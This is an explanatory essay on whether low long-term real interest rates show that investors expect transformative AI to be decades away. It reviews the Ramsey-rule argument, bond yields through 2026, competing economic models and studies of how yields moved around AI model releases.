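# Do financial markets and interest rates imply that AGI is far away?

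## The argument from low interest rates

The interest rate on a long-term government bond depends partly on what investors expect the economy to look like decades from now. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. They concluded that either investors had good reason to expect no such transformation for decades, or bond prices were badly wrong and people who knew better could make a great deal of money.

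The argument is about *transformative AI*, which means AI that either causes human extinction or raises world economic growth to at least 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate. Chow and colleagues call such AI *aligned* if it raises growth and *unaligned* if it causes extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, means AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can, which does not by itself imply any particular rate of growth.

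The argument concerns the *real* interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% gains about 2% in purchasing power. Expected inflation is hard to measure, but some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, such as TIPS in the United States, whose payments rise with prices. The yield on such a bond, which is the annual return to a buyer who holds it to maturity, approximates a real interest rate without requiring an estimate of inflation.

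The argument then has three premises:

1. If investors expect transformative AI within the life of a bond, long-term real rates rise far above their usual level.
2. Long-term real rates are not far above their usual level.
3. Bond prices reflect what the public knows about the future, because a trader who spots a mistake can profit by trading against it.

It follows that investors think transformative AI is unlikely in the next few decades, and that anyone without better information should hesitate to call it likely. The claim about prices is a form of the efficient market hypothesis. Chow and colleagues defend it as a reasonable starting assumption and present their conclusion as one of several models that forecasters should consult.

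### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

People generally prefer to spend similar amounts from year to year, which economists call consumption smoothing. The reason is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar benefits a person less once they are rich. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years therefore has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. When many people expect this, lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

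Expecting extinction also discourages saving, since nobody would be around to spend the money. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out within the year, and otherwise expects the same income as before. At an interest rate of zero, this person would repay only $5 on average for a $10 loan, because nobody repays it if humanity dies out. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the person would owe $20 if humanity survives.

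The Ramsey rule, a standard result in macroeconomics, puts both effects in one line:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience plus the risk of death, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift spending between years when interest rates change. (The 2023 post uses σ for the inverse of this elasticity, but the two are equal when σ = 1.) With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. With σ = 2, growth of 30% still gives a real rate of 16%. In the data that Chow and colleagues collected from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, real rates never went above 5%. High real rates in these data tended to come before faster growth, though economists disagree about how general that link is.

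### The model and its numbers

Because 30% growth is not certain, the post also applies the rule to a case where transformative AI may or may not arrive. The yearly probabilities come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast transformative AI by estimating when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Chow and colleagues smoothed her 2022 figures into a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, which compounds to about 63% over 30 years. The post assumes that the economy grows by 1.8% a year until the technology arrives. The technology then has a 15% chance of being unaligned and ending humanity, a median estimate taken from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Otherwise, growth rises to 30% a year.

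With no prospect of transformative AI, this model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every maturity. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9%. Expecting AI sooner has a much larger effect. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years, with the same yearly odds afterwards, adds 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13. Cotra's probabilities still add 2.1 points if the model assumes a 20% chance that ordinary economic growth stops for good by 2053.

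All these increases are close to the average yearly probability of arrival, and a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years shows why. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives before the payment falls due. If the AI is unaligned, the payment is worth nothing, because its owner is dead. If the AI is aligned, the payment goes to someone who barely needs it. Ten years of 30% growth multiply spending almost fourteenfold, and with σ = 1 an extra dollar then does less than a tenth of the good it would have done on the old path. Buyers are therefore paying almost entirely for the 1 − p chance that nothing transformative happens. The price falls to about 1 − p of its former level, which raises the annual yield over 30 years by about

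−ln(1 − p)/30

This formula and the figures drawn from it in this section are this reference's own calculations. The formula reproduces the post's results quite well.

| Investors' forecast | Rise in the 30-year real rate in the model (points) | Rise by the formula (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Cotra's probabilities | 3.1 | 3.3 |
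| 50% chance within ten years | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% chance within five years | 13.0 | 13.9 |

(In every row the yearly risk continues after the date given, so the total chance over 30 years is higher than the one in the left-hand column.)

The formula's estimates are slightly high because an aligned AI that arrives just before the bond matures has had little time to make anyone rich. The formula also explains why it hardly matters whether AI is aligned, since the bond loses nearly all its value to its holder either way. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100%, the 30-year rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

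In the simplest case, investors assign a single probability to AGI arriving within the 30 years. A 10% chance then adds about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance adds about 2.3. Both effects are far smaller than the 31% rate that the Ramsey rule gives when 30% growth is certain and immediate, because a bond's price averages over possible futures, and the futures in which money is still scarce contribute most to that average. Interest rates are therefore strong evidence about whether investors confidently expect AGI soon, but weak evidence about more moderate expectations.

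The formula works only if the bond and the forecast cover the same years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares a one-year interest rate with a twenty-year forecast. Its appendix argues, much as Chow and colleagues do, that investors who saw such a technology coming would drive interest rates up. But an investor who was sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2040 would have no reason to demand a higher rate on a loan that ends next year. One-year rates also depend heavily on central banks, and over such short periods high real rates can even be followed by lower growth, since they slow the economy down.

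### Real rates since 2022

The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. These figures made the premise that rates were low easy to defend.

The argument needs more support now, because long-term real rates have nearly doubled since the post appeared. ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a monthly Federal Reserve series, lists the 30-year real yield at 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026. By mid-July it was 3.05%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the highest since the Treasury resumed sales of 30-year inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) in 2010. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening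 gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports the result of the 20 August 2026 auction. The all-time peak is 4.40%, from the first period of sales between 1998 and 2001, when few of these bonds existed and yields were volatile. Current rates are high by recent standards, but still far below the levels consistent with confidence that AGI will arrive soon.

Investors' views of AI are only one possible cause of the rise. The 30-year rate had already climbed two points during 2022, from −0.4%, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that climb. Chow and colleagues attribute the climb to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Tipswatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps in TIPS yields after the American tariffs of April 2025 and after the start of the war between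 the United States and Iran.

Slower forces push interest rates both up and down. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) treat the real rate as determined by how much wealth people want to hold and the stock of assets available to them. An ageing population saves for retirement, which raises the demand for assets and pushes rates down. Government borrowing adds to the supply and pushes rates up. The researchers find that rising public debt has been a main cause of the recent growth in supply.

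Part of the yield may also compensate investors for risk. *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* (Miller, Paron and Wachter, 2025) attributes the long fall in government bond yields to a shrinking risk of default and inflation, and its calculations for the years since the pandemic suggest that default risk may have returned. TIPS protect investors against inflation but not against default, so on this account some of the recent rise in yields reflects default risk rather than growth.

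In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin said that demand for capital to build data centres was probably already pushing interest rates up, and cited a recent Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Any such rise is weak evidence about transformative AI, because companies would also borrow on this scale for a technology that they expected to be very profitable but not transformative.

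### The missing baseline

To infer the probability of transformative AI from the current interest rate, one would have to know what the rate would be if nobody expected such AI. A similar concept in economics is the natural rate, at which the supply of savings balances the demand for funds over the longer term, but nobody can measure it directly, as Brookings notes in its summary of a paper by Rachel (2025). The model in the 2023 post doesn't provide a reliable baseline either. Even with no chance of AI included, it predicted a rate of 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the error to the model's extreme simplicity (it leaves out precautionary saving, for example) and ask readers to look at the three-point difference that AI makes rather than the level. That is a fair defence of the model, but nobody can observe this difference.

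The implied chance of transformative AI depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the interest rate without AI. The August 2026 rate of 2.97% allows for about a 5% chance within 30 years if the baseline is the model's 2.8%. It allows for about a one-in-three chance if the baseline is the actual rate at the end of 2022 and the whole rise since then is attributed to AI. With a baseline of 0.7%, the average for 2022, it would allow for a 50% chance. None of these is a good estimate of what investors believe, but the wide range shows that the level of interest rates can do little to confirm or rule out a moderate forecast.

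An investor consensus on very short timelines, however, is very hard to reconcile with bond yields. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the model would add 6.5 points to the 30-year rate, so the rate without AI would have to be about −3.5% to produce the current rate. That is lower than even the yield on the British bond of 2021, and it would have to hold in a period of heavy government borrowing and high inflation. The post's further claim, that rates in 2022 did not reflect a high probability of transformative AI over the next 30 to 50 years, was always weaker, and the rise in rates since then has weakened it further.

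### AGI without transformative AI

The argument concerns growth and extinction, and AGI might bring neither. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider defining transformative AI instead as AI that performs every cognitive task people do. They decide the choice of definition does not matter for their purposes, because such AI would plausibly speed up growth enormously.

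The argument depends heavily on that step. Some growth models that the paper reviews include bottlenecks, which are tasks that resist automation and hold back the whole economy however cheap everything else becomes. Even if AI could do any intellectual task, the time needed to build factories, power stations and robots and to run clinical trials might still limit growth. If investors were certain of AGI in five years but expected growth to rise only from 2% to 3% afterwards, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 implies that the 30-year rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher. That rate has risen by more than this since the end of 2022, for reasons that may have little to do with AI, so its level would be weak evidence about when AGI would come.

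The economist Seth Benzell raised a version of this objection when the post first appeared. He had been working on cases in which interest rates stay low because some scarce human contribution captures most of the gains from AI, or in which AI takes over more than half of all jobs and the world's large pool of savings absorbs the shock. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview for the podcast he hosts with Andrey Fradkin, Benzell recalls that Halperin persuaded him these were "AI is a big deal" scenarios, not the one the paper was about. The reply is correct, but it narrows the conclusion considerably, and Halperin accepts this limit. He said in the Mercatus Center interview that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates. The arithmetic supports this. An even chance of 5% growth instead of 2% for the next 30 years would add only about 1.2 points to the 30-year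 rate, less than the rate has risen since the end of 2022.

### The authors' current position

The authors have kept revising the paper, most recently in June 2026. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), that version keeps the core claim that expected growth and expected extinction both raise real rates. It also acknowledges that greater uncertainty about the future can lower rates by giving people a reason to save as a precaution, and an appendix lists models in which faster expected growth need not raise them.

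In interviews, Halperin now describes the argument modestly. He told Benzell and Fradkin that it was a "sanity check", especially on the very shortest timelines, and he declined several times to convert a given interest rate into a probability. In March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he acknowledged that it was the highest in 20 or 25 years but considered it within historical norms. He thinks rates rule out only the most extreme scenario in the near term. He considers a boom like that of the late 1990s entirely plausible, and a far more radical acceleration possible in the longer run.

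His own forecast is more aggressive than anything he infers from the bond market. When Benzell and Fradkin asked him for probabilities, he gave a 10 to 15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030 and a 50 to 80% chance of transformative AI arriving between 2035 and 2050, though he warned that the numbers were very rough. Even the low ends of those ranges add up to a 60% chance by 2050. If investors as a group agreed with him, the 30-year real rate would be about three percentage points higher than it would be without AI. He bases his forecast mainly on other evidence, such as the growing length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. Asked what movement in rates would change his mind, he said that a rise of one more percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested". The 30-year rate was then 2.6%, and by August 2026 it had risen by a little over a third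 of a point.

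## Would expecting AGI raise interest rates?

The argument's first premise rests on the Ramsey rule, which leaves out things that AI might change, such as who gains from growth and how uncertain people are about their own future. US bond yields have also tended to fall around the release of new AI models, which fits poorly with the premise.

### Growth and real rates in past data

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters, which cover 89 countries. They compared the growth that forecasters expected over the next ten years with the ten-year real rate at the time. For one sample, they took the real rate from inflation-linked bonds. For a larger sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. In both cases, they also subtracted an estimate of government default risk.

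The table shows how much the real rate rose for each extra percentage point of expected growth in their November 2023 draft. Each range covers two estimates, one for GDP and one for consumption.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation | Variation in rates explained (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 | 1–27% |
| Change between surveys | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 | 1–6% |
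| Change over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 | 1–5% |
| Change over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 | 3–10% |

Every estimate is positive, and those based on changes, treated in the draft as more reliable, average 0.53. In the Ramsey rule this number is 1/σ, so σ would be about 1.9. But expected growth explains very little of the movement in real rates, and the Ramsey rule is, in the draft's words, "unlikely to be the full story".

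The regressions also don't establish that growth expectations cause the changes in rates. The draft's abstract claims causation, but the test for it, which uses stock-market reactions to new patents, was unfinished. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. They contrast this with earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation and found a weak or negative link.

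Growth from transformative AI would be far outside the range of these data. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. A jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% is 56 times that limit. If the average slope of 0.53 held over the whole jump, real rates would rise by about 15 points, and even a slope of 0.2 would add almost 6. However, the slope comes from ordinary growth, which mostly raised wages along with profits and brought new products at a modest pace. Growth from AI might not follow either pattern, and in that case the historical slope would be a poor guide.

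### Uncertainty

The Ramsey rule in its simple form assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. If growth is uncertain (and follows a lognormal distribution), the rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here Var is the variance of consumption growth. More uncertainty lowers the real rate, because people save more in case they end up poor.

Even when unlikely, these bad futures can outweigh very good ones. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that AI will multiply their income fourteenfold within ten years, and a 10% chance that it will cut their income to a tenth. With σ = 1, the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so the expected benefit in ten years is 0.9/14 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.06 times today's. This person would pay slightly more for a ten-year bond than someone who expected no change in income.

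This exception holds only if bond buyers see a real chance that AI will leave them worse off than they would have been without it. Chow and colleagues point out that if AI makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none, the real rate must rise. So uncertainty about whether growth will be 2% or 30% is not enough to keep rates low.

The effect could still be large for less extreme growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used the scale of investment in AI to infer expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk around it. With σ = 1, the simple Ramsey rule would turn a rise in growth from 2% to 7% into a five-percentage-point rise in the real rate, but in their model the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

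### New goods

Faster growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less useful. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that a steady supply of new goods can prevent this, since people who have plenty of today's goods may still badly want new ones. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes a version of this argument by Nicholas Decker. Televisions have become cheaper and better, and Decker imagines a future in which goods keep their current prices but improve enormously. A dollar would then buy more satisfaction later than now, so people would save more, and interest rates might even fall as AGI approached.

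Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They accept that it could also break if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, because a boom that lifted all incomes equally would leave nobody feeling richer. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates, but by much less than the full model predicts. With Cotra's probabilities and a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned, the chance of extinction within 30 years is about 9%. That adds only a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate, compared with about three points when growth matters too.

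Decker's stronger claim, that rates would fall, is harder to defend. Someone might save more to buy an expensive treatment that added decades of healthy life, but they wouldn't need to if AI also made the treatment cheap and the patient rich. Past growth also brought new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, yet rates still rise with expected growth in the regressions. New goods are therefore a good reason to expect a smaller rise than the Ramsey rule predicts, but a weaker reason to expect no rise at all.

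### Who gets the gains

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as a single household. In models with different households, the real rate depends most on the *marginal saver*, the household that most wants to save. Faster growth raises rates as usual if this household's income grows along with the economy, but rates can fall if AI makes the economy richer and the marginal saver poorer.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which unequal gains raise interest rates sharply and another in which they lower them. In the first model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over all human labour when it arrives, and productivity growth jumps to 30% a year. The wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. In the baseline case, a household's share of this income is proportional to the capital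 it owns when the AI arrives.

Every household therefore tries to get ahead of the others by buying capital. None succeeds, because all households in the model start with the same wealth and beliefs, but their competition still raises interest rates. A household that buys a bond gives up the larger share of future AI income it could have gained by buying capital, so bonds have to pay much more to attract buyers.

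| Forecast of AI arrival | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, with race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, with race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Based on Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Based on Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

(Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.) In this model the race would raise even one-year rates, which Chow and colleagues' argument leaves almost unchanged. But households in the model also save about 80% of economic output, which Maresca calls extreme. The high rates also depend on bonds not counting towards a household's share of AI income. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would need no extra return, and the rush to save would lower both interest rates and the return on capital.

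Maresca's second model has the opposite result. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted under the title *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

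The two models predict opposite effects on interest rates because they make different assumptions about who shares in the gains from AI. In the 2025 model, every household owns capital, so everyone who might buy a bond expects to become much richer once the AI arrives. In the 2026 model, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may miss out on those gains, or find that their labour is worth less. They expect to be poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return.

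This keeps rates low only if something also stops the winners from borrowing. The owners of AI companies would expect to be very rich, so at a real rate near zero they would want to borrow against that wealth, which would push rates back up. For example, they might be unable to borrow enough, or their wealth might be so risky that they too wanted safe assets. The 2026 model is therefore a good reason not to treat low rates as proof that investors expect slow growth, although how far it applies depends on how widely people own the companies that profit from AI.

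### Expecting extinction

In every model that Chow and colleagues review, a higher risk of death raises real rates. The evidence they cite comes mainly from studies of individuals. Baranov and Kohler found that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Also in Malawi, Ciancio and colleagues corrected people's excessive pessimism about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60. Carriers who learned of their condition earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

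These studies support the mechanism, but they are about people who expect to die while the world carries on. Surveys about nuclear war are closer to the case of extinction. The title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, indicates that Americans who worried less about nuclear war saved more, as the theory predicts. The 2023 draft cites this article but reports the opposite, probably by mistake. The draft also cites a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, in which countries with more fear of nuclear war saved less. All of this evidence is correlational, and many people would survive a nuclear war and need their savings.

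A common objection is that people who feared human extinction would not borrow money to spend more. The objection has some force because extinction would make every asset worthless at once. An investor who fears inflation can switch from ordinary bonds to inflation-linked ones, but one who fears extinction has nothing safer to buy and can only save less. If people don't much want to spend more now, interest rates will rise by less than the theory predicts.

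But interest rates could rise without a spending spree. Some people would retire early or stop paying into a pension, which also reduces the supply of savings. At moderate levels of risk, the theory predicts that rates rise by only a fraction of a percentage point, so it doesn't predict dramatic behaviour. Anyone who borrowed heavily would also still have to repay the loan in the far more likely case that humanity survived. The objection matters most for forecasts in which extinction is both likely and near.

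### How bond yields respond to new AI models

Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less (quoted in Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*). Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates for some time.

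Andrews and Farboodi measured how Treasury and TIPS yields moved around major AI model releases. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. Because many of these periods overlap, they used a regression to divide each day's movement among the releases near it. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations might rise, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

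To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards in time. They also split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around the same time. The table gives the p-values, the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect. All are corrected for testing many bonds at once.

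| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

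The evidence for the full set of releases is fairly weak, with only one of the four tests significant at the 5% level. It is much stronger for the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward. Yields did not rise around the disappointing releases, which is odd if investors were simply reacting to the speed of progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news, because the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 also rose slightly around them.

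Another reason for caution is that most of the fall happens in the 10 to 15 days before a release, which makes the link to the release itself less certain, though early access to some models may explain the timing. The result holds when any single date is removed, but it can lose statistical significance without certain pairs or trios. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that one date was wrong, since Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, not January 2025.

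Using the corrected list up to September 2025, they measured how four estimates of the natural rate changed from the day before each release to the day after. In total, the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across these windows. Andrews and Farboodi found an effect in the same direction, but the average fall here was only about a hundredth of a point per release. Over the first half of the decade, the same estimates rose by about a full point from their lows, so the release of new models did not cause the rise in real rates.

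### Why good news about AI might lower yields

If the standard model is right, the fall in yields means that investors became more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress led investors to give up on most of the growth they had expected.

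Another possible explanation in the model is a fall in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Such an outcome would make both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But that price did move for longer maturities, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Greater uncertainty about growth seems to have played little part, because it should lower long-term yields by more the longer the maturity, and that pattern does not appear in the data.

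Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that AI makes US government debt safer because faster economic growth raises tax revenue, while spending on programmes such as Medicare depends mainly on the number of old people. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion and lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points, although elsewhere they put the fall at 1.01 points. On the lower figure, the 0.07-point drop they report in the three days around a release would require only 0.01 points of extra annual growth, which is much easier to believe than a collapse in growth expectations.

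If this were the explanation, good AI news should lower the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a US default. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that market around the releases. Good news should also widen the gap between corporate and government yields, because it would make Treasuries safer relative to corporate bonds, but the gap widened around the disappointing releases instead.

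This is evidence against the fiscal explanation but doesn't rule it out. The swaps cover only five years, while the budget gains build up over decades. Kung and colleagues also expect most of the benefit to come from lower inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and default insurance covers neither. But lower inflation cannot explain why TIPS yields fell too.

Even if the fiscal explanation is right, it does little to explain how rates could stay low during explosive growth. Safer government debt would at most eliminate the part of the yield that compensates for risk, while growth of 30% would raise yields by many times that amount. Kung and colleagues themselves assume in their calculations that real rates eventually rise one for one with productivity growth.

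Maresca's account of unequal gains fits the fall in both kinds of yield, as does a related theory that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers tentative support for such explanations. It added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields rose around their release but fell around the release of closed models. This pattern would fit if investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them among a few owners. Björkegren suggests more cautiously that the terms on which companies release their models may matter as well as the technology, and that AI releases may affect yields less overall than the results for closed models alone imply.

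These movements are too small to show what would happen if investors came to expect growth of 30% a year. But they give reason to doubt that the first sign of growing confidence in AGI would be a gradual rise in real rates. On the evidence so far, investors could become considerably more confident while yields stayed flat or fell.

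## Could bond markets be wrong about AGI?

Even if the prospect of transformative AI would raise interest rates, low rates are evidence against it only if bond prices are good forecasts. People usually defend that premise with the efficient market hypothesis, which has two meanings. It can mean that prices are *accurate*, reflecting about the best forecast anyone could make from public information. It can also mean only that prices are *hard to beat*, so nobody can expect to profit from any mistakes they contain.

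The argument from interest rates depends on bond prices being accurate, but the usual defence of market efficiency shows only that prices are hard to beat. Traders who spot a mistake trade against it until it disappears, so the mistakes that survive are the ones nobody can profit from. The difference between accurate prices and hard-to-beat prices hardly matters for most assets. But suppose one trader knew that humanity would die out in 2045, while everyone else thought this impossible. Bonds due in 2050 would be badly overpriced, and the trader might never profit from knowing this.

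Chow and colleagues think bond prices, like any market price, are almost certainly wrong but still the best guess available. This claim is hard to test because of the joint hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Checking whether prices are correct requires a model of what correct prices would be. If actual prices differ from the model's, either the market or the model could be wrong.

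Chow and colleagues mention this problem, but they assume their model is correct when they offer a choice between long timelines and mispriced bonds. If Maresca's model of unequal gains is right, investors could expect transformative AI soon, price bonds correctly and still accept low yields. Someone who bet on rising rates would lose money even if the AI arrived when expected. For the same reason, the fall in yields around new AI model releases may show that investors take transformative AI seriously, as Andrews and Farboodi suggest, but it doesn't show what they expect from it.

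Quoted TIPS yields would understate the real interest rate if investors expected AI to cause lasting deflation, as a commenter pointed out on the forum LessWrong, where the 2023 post *AGI and the EMH* also appeared. TIPS repay at least their original face value even if consumer prices fall, but the usual yield calculation ignores this guarantee. This effect is unlikely to explain much, since central banks work hard to prevent deflation and British inflation-linked bonds also had very low yields without such a guarantee.

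### How well markets forecast

Chow and colleagues support their trust in markets with two stories. In the first, the economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know which metal the United States had used in its hydrogen bombs. The government had not revealed it. By the post's figures, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement of bomb tests in 1954, while shares in producers of the other candidates stayed flat. Alchian correctly concluded that it was lithium, and RAND suppressed his paper.

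The second story is about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Investors seem to have worked out which contractor was responsible before any definitive information was public. A LessWrong commenter objected that there were only four main contractors, so a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

In both cases the answer already existed, and someone probably knew it or could work it out. Traders could also expect to profit within months. Neither condition holds for a forecast of economic growth in 2050. Chow and colleagues themselves list testing how well markets forecast over long periods as work still to be done.

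Their more relevant evidence is that high real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But inflation-linked bonds are too new to test this many times. The American data start in 1999 and the comparison ends in 2022, so only four year-end rates have a full 20 years of growth after them, and those 20-year periods overlap almost entirely. The British data go back to 1985, which is too short for two separate 20-year periods. Also, no country in the sample came close to explosive growth.

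Markets did less well at the start of the Covid pandemic. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics recalled that some people had seen the pandemic coming and bought options that paid off in the stock market crash that began on 20 February 2020. Another commenter replied that the warnings they cited dated from 16 and 17 February, only a few days before the crash. A delay of days or weeks would matter little if investors had years to notice the effects of AI. But the delay could be longer for AI, because a pandemic is a far more familiar danger and Covid was already killing people when the market was slow to react.

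### The bet against long-term bonds

If bond prices are wrong about AI, people who recognize the error should be able to profit. The simplest way is to *short* long-term bonds, which means borrowing and selling them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Chow and colleagues note that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

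The potential profit depends on a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The post suggests shorting a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20. By this rule, a three-point rise in yields would cut the fund's price by about 60%, though the rule overstates large falls. The table compares this estimate with the exact change for a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, starting from the yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

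| Change in real yield | Price change by the duration rule | Exact price change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up 3 points, to 4.6% | −60% | −44% |
| Up to 2.97%, the August 2026 level | −27% | −24% |
| Down 2 points, to −0.4%, the level at the start of 2022 | +40% | +49% |

Chow and colleagues estimate that at least $1 trillion is at stake in the whole Treasury market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of this sensitivity comes from bonds with more than ten years to maturity. Traders could not collect the $1 trillion, which is the total loss to bondholders, because shorting trillions of dollars of bonds would push yields up long before the position was complete.

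So far the bet has made money. If yields on all long-term TIPS rose as much as the 30-year yield, the price of the borrowed bonds had fallen about 24% by August 2026. The short seller must also pay the lender the bonds' inflation adjustment and their real yield, which adds up to about 8% over the period, but earns interest on the cash from the sale. The profit before fees would be about 17% of the amount sold short if that cash only kept pace with inflation, and about 24% if it earned 2% a year above inflation.

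This profit is not evidence that investors have come to expect AGI soon, because a short position gains from any rise in real yields, and this rise has several plausible causes besides AI. The same bet would have earned more in 2022 alone, mostly before ChatGPT came out. Yields have also tended to fall around the release of new AI models, so news about AI may have reduced the profit.

### Would anyone correct the mistake?

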